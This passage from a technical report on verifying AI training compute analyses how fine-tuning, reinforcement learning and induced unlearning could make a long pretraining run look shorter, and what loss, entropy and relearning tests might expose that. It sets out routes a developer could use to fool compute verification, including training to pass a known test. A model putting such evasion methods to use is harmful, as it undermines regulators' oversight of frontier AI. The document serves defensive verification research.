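P is the number of parameters, D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, and r is the share of replayed text. A, B, E, α and β are constants fitted separately for each kind of text. Forgetting increases with the amount of fine-tuning text, because more text means more steps, and decreases with model size. The formula's average error was 0.49%.

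The table below applies the published constants to the largest model, pretrained on 100 billion tokens, after fine-tuning on 30 million tokens. The last column, an original calculation with the 2022 scaling-law coefficients, gives the number of pretraining tokens a verifier would infer without knowing about the fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning text | Rise in loss, no replay | Rise in loss, 1% replay | Apparent pretraining tokens, no replay |
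|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 0.20 nats | 0.06 nats | 19 billion |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.17 | 0.07 | 23 billion |
| GitHub code | 0.12 | 0.06 | 34 billion |
| Wikipedia | 0.07 | 0.06 | 51 billion |

Loss rises most on text that differs most from ordinary web pages, as Bethune and colleagues also observe. Replaying 1% of pretraining text removes most of the difference between the four cases. In one of their runs, the replayed text was only about 600,000 tokens.

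Even with replay, the rise doesn't fall much below 0.06 nats, because E is 0.05 or 0.06 for every kind of text. Bethune and colleagues attribute this to the learning rate, which is higher in fine-tuning than at the end of pretraining and so undoes part of the benefit of that final phase. If they are right, the loss would rise even if the new training used only more pretraining text. For the model in the table, a rise of 0.06 nats makes a run of 100 billion tokens look like one of 56 billion.

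Small models lost much more of the progress that pretraining had made in reducing the loss, up to 80% for the smallest. The largest model tested had only 1.27 billion parameters, so the formula is untested at the sizes that matter for compute limits.

Continued pretraining on new documents has a similar drawback. *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (2024) trained models on new documents until their perplexity on those documents approached one. The models then answered more questions about the documents correctly but lost some of the knowledge they had gained in pretraining.

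### Longer pretraining makes a model more fragile

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that the amount by which fine-tuning raises the loss depends on how long the model was pretrained. If the rise were the same for any length of pretraining, a verifier could fine-tune the reference checkpoints in a similar way and compare them with the unknown model.

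"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" reports experiments that fine-tuned public checkpoints of OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining. The base checkpoints kept improving throughout, but the tuned versions did not. After instruction tuning, the model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on standard benchmarks. It performed about as well as a tuned model pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model did not show this decline at up to 3 trillion tokens. The checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate fell over time, so the length of training was not the only difference between them.

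To remove that problem, the team pretrained small models (15 million to 90 million parameters) on budgets from 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, with a complete learning-rate schedule for each budget. They fine-tuned these models on mathematics, code and question answering, among other tasks, and measured perplexity on web text before and after. At a fixed fine-tuning learning rate, perplexity rose more in models that had been pretrained longer. Adding random noise to the weights had the same effect. When the changes to the weights were large enough, perplexity after tuning first fell with longer pretraining and then rose.

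Suppose three models, trained on 16, 64 and 128 billion tokens, have perplexities of 30, 27 and 26 on web text, and the same fine-tuning raises them by 2, 5 and 8 (all figures are invented). The tuned models then score 32, 32 and 34. A verifier can't tell the first two apart, and the third, which had the longest run, looks the least trained. If the loss after tuning follows a curve of this shape, one measured loss can correspond to two different training durations, and more test text won't show which is correct.

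Springer and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified network that learns one feature of the data at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Each feature it learns gives later changes more to disturb. Under random noise, disturbing a feature weaker than a certain threshold hurts more than having the feature helps. The network learns the weakest features last, so the gains from late pretraining disappear first. The theory covers only two-layer linear networks, which are far simpler than real language models.

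A verifier who has the base model could also use this fragility by adding noise of a fixed size to the weights and measuring how much the loss rises. In Springer and colleagues' small models, that rise grew steadily with the number of pretraining tokens, so it might be used to estimate training duration without relying on the loss itself. Nobody appears to have tested whether this measurement can distinguish a longer run from a better training recipe.

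### Two predictions about which text suffers

A short pretraining run and a long run followed by fine-tuning can have the same average loss. A loss profile could distinguish them only if shorter training and fine-tuning raise the loss on different groups of tokens. Shorter training should raise it mostly on late-learned tokens, because the model has already learned the others. Fine-tuning might raise it most on text least like the tuning data. Tuning on code, for example, would then damage predictions of prose more than predictions of code.

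The next table uses the invented reference curves for prose, facts and code from the earlier section on scaling laws. It also uses that section's consistency check, which estimates a training duration separately from each group. All the models follow the reference recipe.

| Model | Loss on prose | Loss on facts | Loss on code | Durations read off (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 trillion tokens, no tuning | 2.122 | 1.864 | 1.072 | 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 |
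| 1 trillion tokens, no tuning | 2.180 | 2.000 | 1.200 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 |
| 4 trillion tokens, tuned on code, most damage to unlike text | 2.322 | 2.014 | 1.092 | 0.13, 0.89, 3.1 |
| 4 trillion tokens, tuned, most damage to late-learned text | 2.182 | 1.994 | 1.202 | 0.96, 1.05, 0.98 |

If fine-tuning raises loss most on text unlike the tuning data, the estimates of training duration disagree and the verifier knows that something is wrong. But if it raises loss most on text the model learned late in training, the tuned model passes the check with an estimated duration that is a quarter of the true one.

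The evidence that fine-tuning raises loss most on text unlike the tuning data is weak. Bethune and colleagues found that tuning on unusual text causes more forgetting, but they always measured forgetting on the same kind of web text. Their result therefore doesn't show which test documents a given tuning set makes the model forget, which a verifier needs to know.

Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, fine-tuned OLMo models separately on 85 instruction tasks and recorded how much each task raised the loss on each of about 140,000 pretraining documents. They then compared these rises with the similarity between the tasks and the documents, measured by shared words, by the model's internal representations, and by whether the task and the document pushed the weights in the same direction. In OLMo-1B, none of these measures had a correlation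 above 0.1 with the rise in loss, and the correlation for shared words was −0.05.

Jin and Ren found that a much simpler pattern explained the results better. They gave each task a strength and each document a vulnerability, and approximated each rise in loss as the product of the two. For a task of strength 2, documents with vulnerabilities of 0.01 and 0.04 would have rises of 0.02 and 0.08. The approximation explained more than half of the variation in forgetting in the OLMo experiments, so the loss rose most on largely the same documents whatever the model learned. With three such patterns added together, the share rose to at least 69%. It was above 88% for Pythia but only about 65% for the newer OLMo 2 models.

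The remaining variation did depend on the task. Loss on Stack Overflow pages rose less than usual when OLMo-7B learned to summarise and more than usual when it learned certain paraphrasing tasks. All the tasks consisted of instructions with answers, which are unlike most web documents, so the tasks may have varied too little in their similarity to the documents to show a strong effect. Similarity might also affect the average rise in loss over a large group of documents, even if it predicts little about a single one.

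Changes in task scores don't always track task similarity either. *Amuro and Char* (2024) found that models fine-tuned on classification tasks lost on average 61.4% of their performance on text-generation tasks, while models fine-tuned on generation tasks performed about as well on classification as before. The two kinds of task are equally similar whichever one the model is fine-tuned on, so similarity alone can't explain the difference.

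How a model first learned something also affects how well it retains it. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of web text, adding a small amount of text about music in some runs. They then trained all the models on the music text until they stopped improving, at nearly the same loss, and fine-tuned them on chemistry. The more music text a model had seen during pretraining, the lower its loss on music was afterwards. Two models with nearly equal losses can therefore respond differently to the same later training if their pretraining differed.

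Springer and colleagues' theory points towards the unwelcome case in the last row of the table, since the features their simplified network learns last are the first to lose their value under random noise. Their experiments on language models measured benchmark scores and average perplexity, so they don't show whether late-learned tokens suffer most.

Researchers could use public models to test whether fine-tuning raises loss mainly on the tokens a model learned late. They would use OLMo or Pythia checkpoints to find when each group of tokens was learned, fine-tune the final model on several kinds of data, and see which groups' losses rise. If those groups differ from the late-learned ones, a verifier could recognise the typical pattern of fine-tuning damage and subtract it. Deliberate forgetting is harder to correct for because the developer chooses what the model loses.

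### Computation that a pretraining profile misses

Reinforcement learning generally causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found this across several tasks and models, and *RL's Razor* (2025) reports the same.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the difference by where the training text comes from. Supervised fine-tuning uses answers from outside the model, including tokens to which the model gives a very low probability, and raises the probability of those tokens. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.001, it will write that token about once in 1,000 attempts, so training rarely has a chance to reinforce it. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly changes how likely the model is to give answers it could already produce. Developers often also add a penalty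 for moving away from the original model's predictions.

*RL's Razor* measures this movement as the KL divergence on the new task, which is the average difference between the two models' log-probabilities. The paper found that this divergence reliably predicted forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On one dataset, a larger divergence came with more forgetting, but on another the correlation was often negative. Each comparison covered only six training methods, so neither result is firm.

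In the experiments of *Retaining by Doing*, each answer receives a reward of either 0 or 1. A model might generate thousands of tokens of reasoning for each reward, and each token takes computation. Reinforcement learning can therefore use a great deal of computation while changing the model's predictions on ordinary text very little.

In an invented example, a developer pretrains a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens and then trains it on 15 trillion tokens of its own answers. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six.

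| Stage | Tokens | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 10 trillion | 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Writing the answers | 15 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Training on the answers | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | | 1.26 × 10²⁵ |

The total exceeds the European Union's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and would do so even without the compute spent generating the answers. A verifier who estimated the pretraining duration perfectly would calculate 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the threshold. If the reinforcement learning had slightly raised the loss on ordinary text, the estimate would be even lower.

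The Commission's guidelines count computation used for fine-tuning, so a developer who declared only the pretraining would break them. A pretraining profile would still support the false declaration. The verifier could look for traces of reinforcement learning in the kind of text that reinforcement learning rewards, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. To estimate a number of tokens from those traces, the verifier would need a set of reference models with known amounts of reinforcement learning, and no such set appears to exist.

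## Induced forgetting compared with models that never learned

Researchers developed induced forgetting, usually called "unlearning", to remove private details, copyrighted text and dangerous knowledge from models. A developer who wanted to hide a long pretraining run might use it to raise the loss on text that models learn to predict only after long training. A verifier could detect this only if a model that has forgotten something differs measurably from one that never learned it.

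### The retrained reference

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.1 nats per token on articles about a minor novelist, and its developer wants to remove what it learned about her. (The figures are invented.) A model never trained on text about her would still have learned English and the usual shape of a biography, so its loss might be 2.9. If the developer stops when the loss reaches 2.4, the model retains some information about the novelist. If the developer continues until the loss reaches 4.5, the model predicts the articles worse than one never trained on text about her, which is a sign of tampering.

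The standard comparison for induced forgetting is a retrained reference, a model trained from scratch without the data in question. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (Chen, Pal and colleagues, 2025) describes retraining as the commonly accepted gold standard, but too expensive for large language models. Developers instead use cheaper approximate methods. Some raise the model's loss on the unwanted text, some train the model to avoid that text as a bad answer, and some scramble the activations it produces.

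Most unlearning research compares a model that was made to forget a subject with one retrained without that subject but fully trained on everything else. To find out how long a model was trained, a verifier instead needs to compare it with a model trained for less time with the same recipe. That model was trained on some of every subject, but in all of them it is bad at predicting the tokens that models learn late in training. The unlearning research is therefore only indirect evidence about training duration.

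### The TOFU test

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, made retrained references with little compute. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, so no pretrained model could have learned anything about them. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and the smaller Phi-1.5 on all 4,000 pairs, then tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The reference was the same base model fine-tuned only on the other authors.

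For each question about a forgotten author, the team calculated a truth ratio:

R = average over wrong answers of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) / P(right answer)^(1/length)

P is the probability the model gives to the whole answer after the question, and length is the answer's number of tokens. Each term equals e^(−mean per-token loss), so the ratio compares the loss on right and wrong answers. If the right answer has a mean loss of 0.5 nats and every wrong answer has 1.2, R is e^(−0.7), or 0.50. A model that knows nothing about the author might have a loss of 1.1 on every answer, which gives R = 1. The team reworded the right answer because fine-tuning makes the exact wording in the training data unusually probable. They also wrote five wrong answers in the same form.

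Two models trained on the same data with different random seeds can give a text different probabilities, so Maini and colleagues compared the whole distribution of truth ratios. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For any value x, one finds the share of questions whose ratio is at most x, separately for each model. The test statistic D is the largest difference between the two shares at any x. With n questions for one model and m for the other, the p-value is approximately

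p ≈ 2 × exp(−2 × D² × n × m / (n + m))

A low p-value means that the two distributions differ. A high one means that the test can't distinguish the unlearned model from the reference.

In an invented example with five questions, the retrained reference has ratios of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90, 1.00 and 1.10, and the unlearned model has ratios of 0.95, 1.05, 1.20, 1.30 and 1.40.

| Value x | Reference: share at or below x | Unlearned model: share at or below x | Difference |
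|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1.10 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 1.20 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1.40 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

D is 0.6 and the formula gives p = 0.33, so five questions are too few to show a difference, and the approximation is rough for so few. With 50 questions per model, the same D would give p = 3 × 10⁻⁸. The unlearned model's ratios are higher than the reference's, so it disfavours the right answers more than a model that never read them would. The p-value doesn't show the direction of the difference, so a verifier has to look at the ratios too.

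Twenty authors give 400 questions, and with that many, a D of 0.096 gives p = 0.05. When Maini and colleagues compared the reference with a model trained on all the authors, p was 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹, which by the formula means a D of about 0.33. Comparing references trained on 90%, 95% and 99% of the data with one another, on questions none of them had seen, gave p-values between 0.77 and 0.99, so the test raised no false alarms among these models.

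None of the four unlearning methods in the study worked well. With two authors to forget, every p-value stayed below 0.05 even after ten passes over the forgotten questions. With larger sets, some models reached high p-values, but only after becoming useless. One began an answer sensibly and then repeated the word "running". Maini and colleagues point out that a model producing gibberish can pass the test, because it gives similarly tiny probabilities to right and wrong answers. They therefore also measured how well each model performed on other questions.

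### Later benchmarks

By 2026, at least one method could pass the TOFU test. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports results for three families of multilingual models, whose p-values ranged from 6 × 10⁻²⁴ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ before unlearning. UNLEARN was the only method that raised the p-value above 0.1 in all three families while keeping performance on other questions close to the original.

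Passing the test doesn't show that the model resembles a retrained reference in other ways. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) plotted unlearned models' loss on each answer against the reference's loss, and found that the score depends heavily on whether the answers are original or reworded. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) criticises TOFU for testing models on the questions they trained on. It rewords the questions and adds tests of whether a model still treats a text as part of its training data. *K-Bench* (2026) objects that the main benchmarks, and the OpenUnlearning toolkit that combines them, check one output channel and count unlearning as successful when that channel stops leaking.

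Retrained models remain in use as a reference despite these criticisms. *FAME* (2025), a benchmark built on fictional actors, trains a "Gold" model only on the data to keep and ranks unlearning methods by how close the resulting models are to it.

The main weakness of these benchmarks for estimating training duration is the source of the forgotten knowledge. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) explains that in TOFU and in MUSE, a benchmark of news and books, the model learned the material through brief fine-tuning just before the experiment. In WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, the knowledge comes from the model's general training, including pretraining. WMDP is therefore closer to a verifier's problem, but producing a retrained reference model for it requires another pretraining run.

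### Models whose data left the subject out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. One trained on unfiltered text. For others, the team removed documents containing terms associated with dangerous biology, which made up 8.4% of the documents in the main phase. The filtered models went through their smaller corpus slightly more than once, so that all the models trained for the same length.

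The team compared the filtered models with copies of the unfiltered model after circuit breaking, which trains small added matrices to change the network's activations on the unwanted text and preserve them on other text. The two approaches gave similar results on ordinary questions, and both barely affected general knowledge. The circuit-broken models scored slightly lower on multiple-choice questions about the dangerous subject. When the team scored each answer's perplexity separately, the filtered models scored slightly lower, doing no better than chance. A verifier with only these scores would struggle to tell which model had never learned the subject.

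When the team trained each model on 305 million tokens of text about the subject, over 10,000 steps, the filtered models resisted regaining the knowledge, whereas earlier work had undone other safeguards within several hundred steps. Training on WikiText, a collection of encyclopaedia articles with no special connection to the subject, quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' scores on the subject.

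The team also tested the models on 1,000 questions it wrote, each with a passage containing the answer. The filtered models answered well by reading the passage, but the circuit-broken models often could not use it. This suggests a test that needs only loss. If an unfamiliar name appears twice in a document, a model that never learned the name should predict it much better the second time, because it can copy it. A model trained to scramble the subject might have a high loss both times.

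These results don't show how a model from a shorter run would behave, because the filtered models received as much training as the others and lacked only data on one subject. Circuit breaking is meant to stop a model from using certain knowledge, and its designers had no reason to make the model look as if it had never learned it. A method designed to imitate a less-trained model might leave weaker signs that the model had been altered.

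### Traces in answers and activations

Chen and colleagues tested whether someone could recognise an unlearned model without asking it about the forgotten subject. They made copies of four instruction-tuned models, with 7 billion to 34 billion parameters, that had unlearned the WMDP material by one of two methods. RMU pushes the model's activations on the unwanted text towards a fixed random vector. NPO treats the text as examples of bad answers and trains the model away from them. Chen and colleagues then trained a small classifier to decide whether an answer came from the original model or the unlearned copy.

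A classifier could identify models that had undergone NPO from their written answers with 99% to 100% accuracy, even for the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model and on prompts unrelated to the forgotten subject. RMU was harder to detect. The classifier recognised Zephyr's answers to WMDP questions 91% of the time, but on general-knowledge questions its accuracy was 54%, close to guessing, compared with 96% for the 34-billion-parameter Yi model.

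The activations just before the model's output were much more revealing. A classifier trained on them distinguished an RMU copy from its original with 98% to nearly 100% accuracy. Some of these classifiers also worked on other models. The one trained on Zephyr was right 99% of the time on Yi and 75% on Llama 3.1, but the one trained on Llama 3.1 did little better than chance on the other three models. Classifiers trained only on answers about the forgotten subject dropped to between 52% and 61% accuracy on general-knowledge questions.

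The experiments test whether a model differs from its own original, but a suspicious verifier usually doesn't have the original. The classifiers may also be responding to changes that any further training would cause. To distinguish induced forgetting from a short training run, the classifiers would have to learn from examples of both.

The team also found that after NPO, models tended to be very sure of their next token on the forgotten subject. The team used features such as the entropy of the predictions, which measures how uncertain the model is, to recognise questions about that subject with more than 70% accuracy. Pretraining penalises confident mistakes, so a less-trained model's entropy should roughly match its loss. If its average loss on specialist terms is 4 nats, its entropy there should be around 4 nats. An unlearned model with the same loss but an entropy of 1 nat would be confidently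 wrong. A verifier can measure loss and entropy on any text, although nobody appears to have set thresholds for comparing them.

### How fast lost material returns

A model that still holds some trace of forgotten knowledge should regain it faster than a model that never had it. O'Brien and colleagues quote an explanation from Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, which a little further training can remove. The new training text doesn't have to contain the lost facts. In *BLUR* (2025), every kind of harmless text the researchers tried brought back some of the unlearned knowledge, and text that overlapped more with the forgotten material brought back more.

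Relearning can reveal differences between models that don't show up in loss or accuracy. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compared two unlearning methods at points where the models had almost identical accuracy on the forgotten questions and similar loss on WikiText. After the same further training, one model recovered consistently less of the lost knowledge than the other.

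To interpret relearning speed, a verifier needs to know how fast a model with no previous knowledge learns the same material. *UNO* (2025) measured this for image generators that had forgotten one class of picture, giving each unlearned model and a retrained reference 50 updates on 20 examples. Every unlearned model then produced fewer pictures of the forgotten class than the reference did on handwritten digits, but more on celebrity faces. Each result comes from a single run with 128 generated pictures, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain. Still, the digit results show that slow relearning doesn't prove that a model never learned the material, since the unlearning method may have left it resistant to learning that class.

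Fast learning doesn't prove earlier knowledge either. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) pretrained a 7-billion-parameter model on text from which the researchers had filtered the programming language Rust. After 15,000 steps they resumed training on the unfiltered text. At that point, 17.6% of the model's Rust programs compiled, compared with 44.7% for a model that had seen Rust throughout. After another 500 million tokens, the figures were 37.4% and 41.1%. The filter had missed 259,000 tokens of Rust, the amount in 117 million tokens of unfiltered text. At that rate, the 500 million tokens included about 1.1 million tokens of Rust.

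This model nearly caught up on a subject it had hardly seen, yet the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted 305 million tokens of targeted text. The difference is probably due in part to the material. A model that knows other programming languages already has most of what it needs for Rust, but it has to learn isolated biological facts one at a time. The Rust experiment also continued pretraining at the same learning rate, while the biology experiment used the lower rate typical of fine-tuning.

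Relearning speed is therefore informative only when compared with that of a reference model given the same additional training. A verifier who suspects that a model is a disguised long run would train both it and an honest short run on the same late-learned material. If the suspect model learned several times faster, the innocent explanation would be that its training recipe had prepared it unusually well, and the verifier could check the rest of its loss profile for other signs of such a recipe.

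### Wrong answers on material learned early

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* shows forgetting more clearly in an arithmetic experiment. The researchers resumed training a small eight-layer transformer from steps 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 of a 400,000-step run. In 5% of the new data, they gave wrong answers to kinds of problems the model had learned in its first 5,000 steps. This raised the loss without slowing later progress. They checked single problems in the run resumed from step 100,000 and found that the rise in loss came from problems the model had previously solved and now got wrong.

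The model therefore had the loss of an earlier checkpoint but improved at the rate of its actual position in training. In an ordinary run, a given loss comes with a particular rate of improvement. On the invented curve for prose from the earlier scaling-law calculation, a model trained on 1 trillion tokens has a loss of 2.180 nats and improves by 0.0047 over the next 100 billion tokens. A model trained on 4 trillion has a loss of 2.122 and improves by 0.0008. If induced forgetting raised the second model's loss to 2.180 without changing its rate of improvement, it would improve about a sixth as fast as expected from its loss.

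That test would be less simple on real text. The wrong answers stayed in the arithmetic data, so the model could not recover what it had lost. On clean text, forgotten material might return quickly and make the loss fall faster than in a short run. Only a true short run should improve at the pace of the reference, so either slower or faster improvement would distinguish the altered model. Restarting training also raises a finished model's loss, so the verifier would have to restart the reference in the same way. For a 70-billion-parameter model, 100 billion tokens of extra training would take 4.2 × 10²² FLOP.

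False information doesn't always make a model forget. O'Brien and colleagues mixed error-filled rewrites of biology documents into the last phase of pretraining for models trained on filtered data. This often raised the models' scores on questions about the dangerous subject, perhaps because the documents made them familiar enough with biology to guess better.

### Marks of forgetting in a loss profile

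These studies suggest that induced forgetting would leave signs that less training would not. The loss on the target material may be higher than that of a model that never learned it, as in the worked example of the truth ratio. The damage should also fall off quickly outside the target material. When Maini and colleagues used one of their methods to make Llama 2 forget ten invented authors, its answers got sharply worse about the other invented authors and somewhat worse about real authors, while its general knowledge hardly changed. A shorter training run would instead raise the loss on late-learned tokens in every subject.

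Damage to early-learned tokens is probably the strongest sign of induced forgetting. A model trained on only 50 billion tokens already predicts common words well, so a high loss on them can't come from stopping a long run early. The unlearned Yi model in Chen and colleagues' example repeated the word "answer" and produced no coherent sentence when asked about a forgotten subject. Such a model would probably have a high loss on both the grammar and the facts of a technical article, while a less-trained model would have a high loss only on the facts.

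The average loss over a large group can hide the boundary between forgotten and retained documents. A mean rise of 0.10 nats across 400 documents could come from a shorter run that left nearly every document about 0.10 worse, or from forgetting one subject, which left 40 documents 1.00 worse and the other 360 unchanged. The verifier should therefore compare individual documents with the reference, or apply a test like TOFU's to the distribution of their losses.

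The consistency check estimates training duration separately from each group of text. The next table applies it to five imaginary models whose developers all declared 1 trillion training tokens. It uses the earlier invented curves for prose, facts and code, and adds common words, whose loss settles at 0.50 nats early in training.

| Model | Common words | Prose | Facts | Code | Durations read off (trillion tokens) |
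|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion tokens, unaltered | 0.50 | 2.180 | 2.000 | 1.200 | over 0.1, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 |
| 4 trillion, forgot some code | 0.50 | 2.125 | 1.870 | 1.200 | over 0.1, 3.7, 3.7, 1.0 |
| 4 trillion, forgot code, overshot | 0.53 | 2.140 | 1.890 | 1.900 | 0.09, 2.5, 2.9, 0.05 |
| 4 trillion, code filtered out of its data | 0.50 | 2.122 | 1.864 | 1.600 | over 0.1, 4.0, 4.0, 0.12 |
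| 4 trillion, forgot a little of everything | 0.50 | 2.180 | 2.000 | 1.200 | over 0.1, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 |

The second model fails the check because its losses on prose and facts still look like those of a long run. The third fails more clearly, since even its loss on common words suggests a run of 90 billion tokens, and no single duration fits its other losses. The model with filtered data fails in much the same way, although nobody made it forget anything. The check alone can't distinguish forgetting from filtering, so the verifier would need relearning speed, the use of information in context or the developer's data records. In all three cases, the losses on prose and facts are inconsistent with the declared 1 trillion tokens, provided that the recipe matches the reference.

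The last model passes, like the fine-tuned model in the previous section whose damage fell mostly on late-learned text.

### Forgetting that could pass for a shorter run

It is unclear whether such a model is possible. The unlearning studies had narrow targets, but a developer hiding a long training run would need mild forgetting across all the tokens that models learn to predict last in pretraining. Random noise in the weights, or ordinary fine-tuning, might cause some of this forgetting by accident if it damages late-learned features most, as Springer and colleagues' theory suggests.

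Broad forgetting looks difficult to control. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that unlearning got steadily harder as the amount to forget grew from 1% to 10% of the TOFU data, and that forgetting conflicted most with general performance at 10%. Maini and colleagues saw the same conflict. That 10% covers 20 invented authors, far less material than the difference between a run of 1 trillion tokens and one of 4 trillion. But these researchers wanted to keep everything else intact, whereas a developer imitating a shorter run would accept a model that is somewhat worse at everything.

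A developer might also train a model to pass a known test. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, warns that relying too much on one benchmark may produce models optimised for the test instead of models that have forgotten. This can happen unintentionally when researchers choose the methods and settings that score best, but a developer who knew a verifier's texts, groups and reference curves could do it on purpose. The verifier can make this harder by keeping the texts secret, drawing new ones after receiving the weights, and adding measurements that loss doesn't determine, such as uncertainty or relearning speed, but it can't rule out that the developer prepared for those too.

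Developers have some reason not to hide a long training run this way. If a model predicted all ordinary text as badly as one trained for less time, it would probably also perform about as well as that model, because models with equal perplexity tend to have similar abilities. The developer would then lose most of the benefit of the extra training. Hiding the run would make sense mainly if the developer could restore the lost abilities with little training after the inspection, or kept the original weights and gave the verifier only the altered copy. If little training is enough to restore the abilities, the model should also recover quickly in the verifier's own relearning test. However, the verifier cannot tell from the altered copy's loss profile whether the developer kept the original weights.

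A direct test would compare an unlearned model with an earlier checkpoint from its own pretraining run, but the three main studies in this section made other comparisons. Chen and colleagues compared unlearned models with their originals, and O'Brien and colleagues used models trained on filtered data for the same duration. Maini and colleagues came closest, comparing their reference models with the base model before it was trained on any invented authors, which is a kind of earlier checkpoint. The test found no difference between the two on the authors to be forgotten, but it did find one on the authors the reference models had been trained on. So a model that lacks one subject can match a model from an earlier stage on that subject and differ from it elsewhere, though neither of these models had been through unlearning.

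The public checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo would allow the full comparison. Researchers could apply existing unlearning methods to a final model, find the earlier checkpoint with the same average loss, and test whether the two models also match in their loss on each group of tokens, the uncertainty of their predictions and their speed of relearning. They would first have to give the earlier checkpoint a final phase of training at a low learning rate, as in a finished run.
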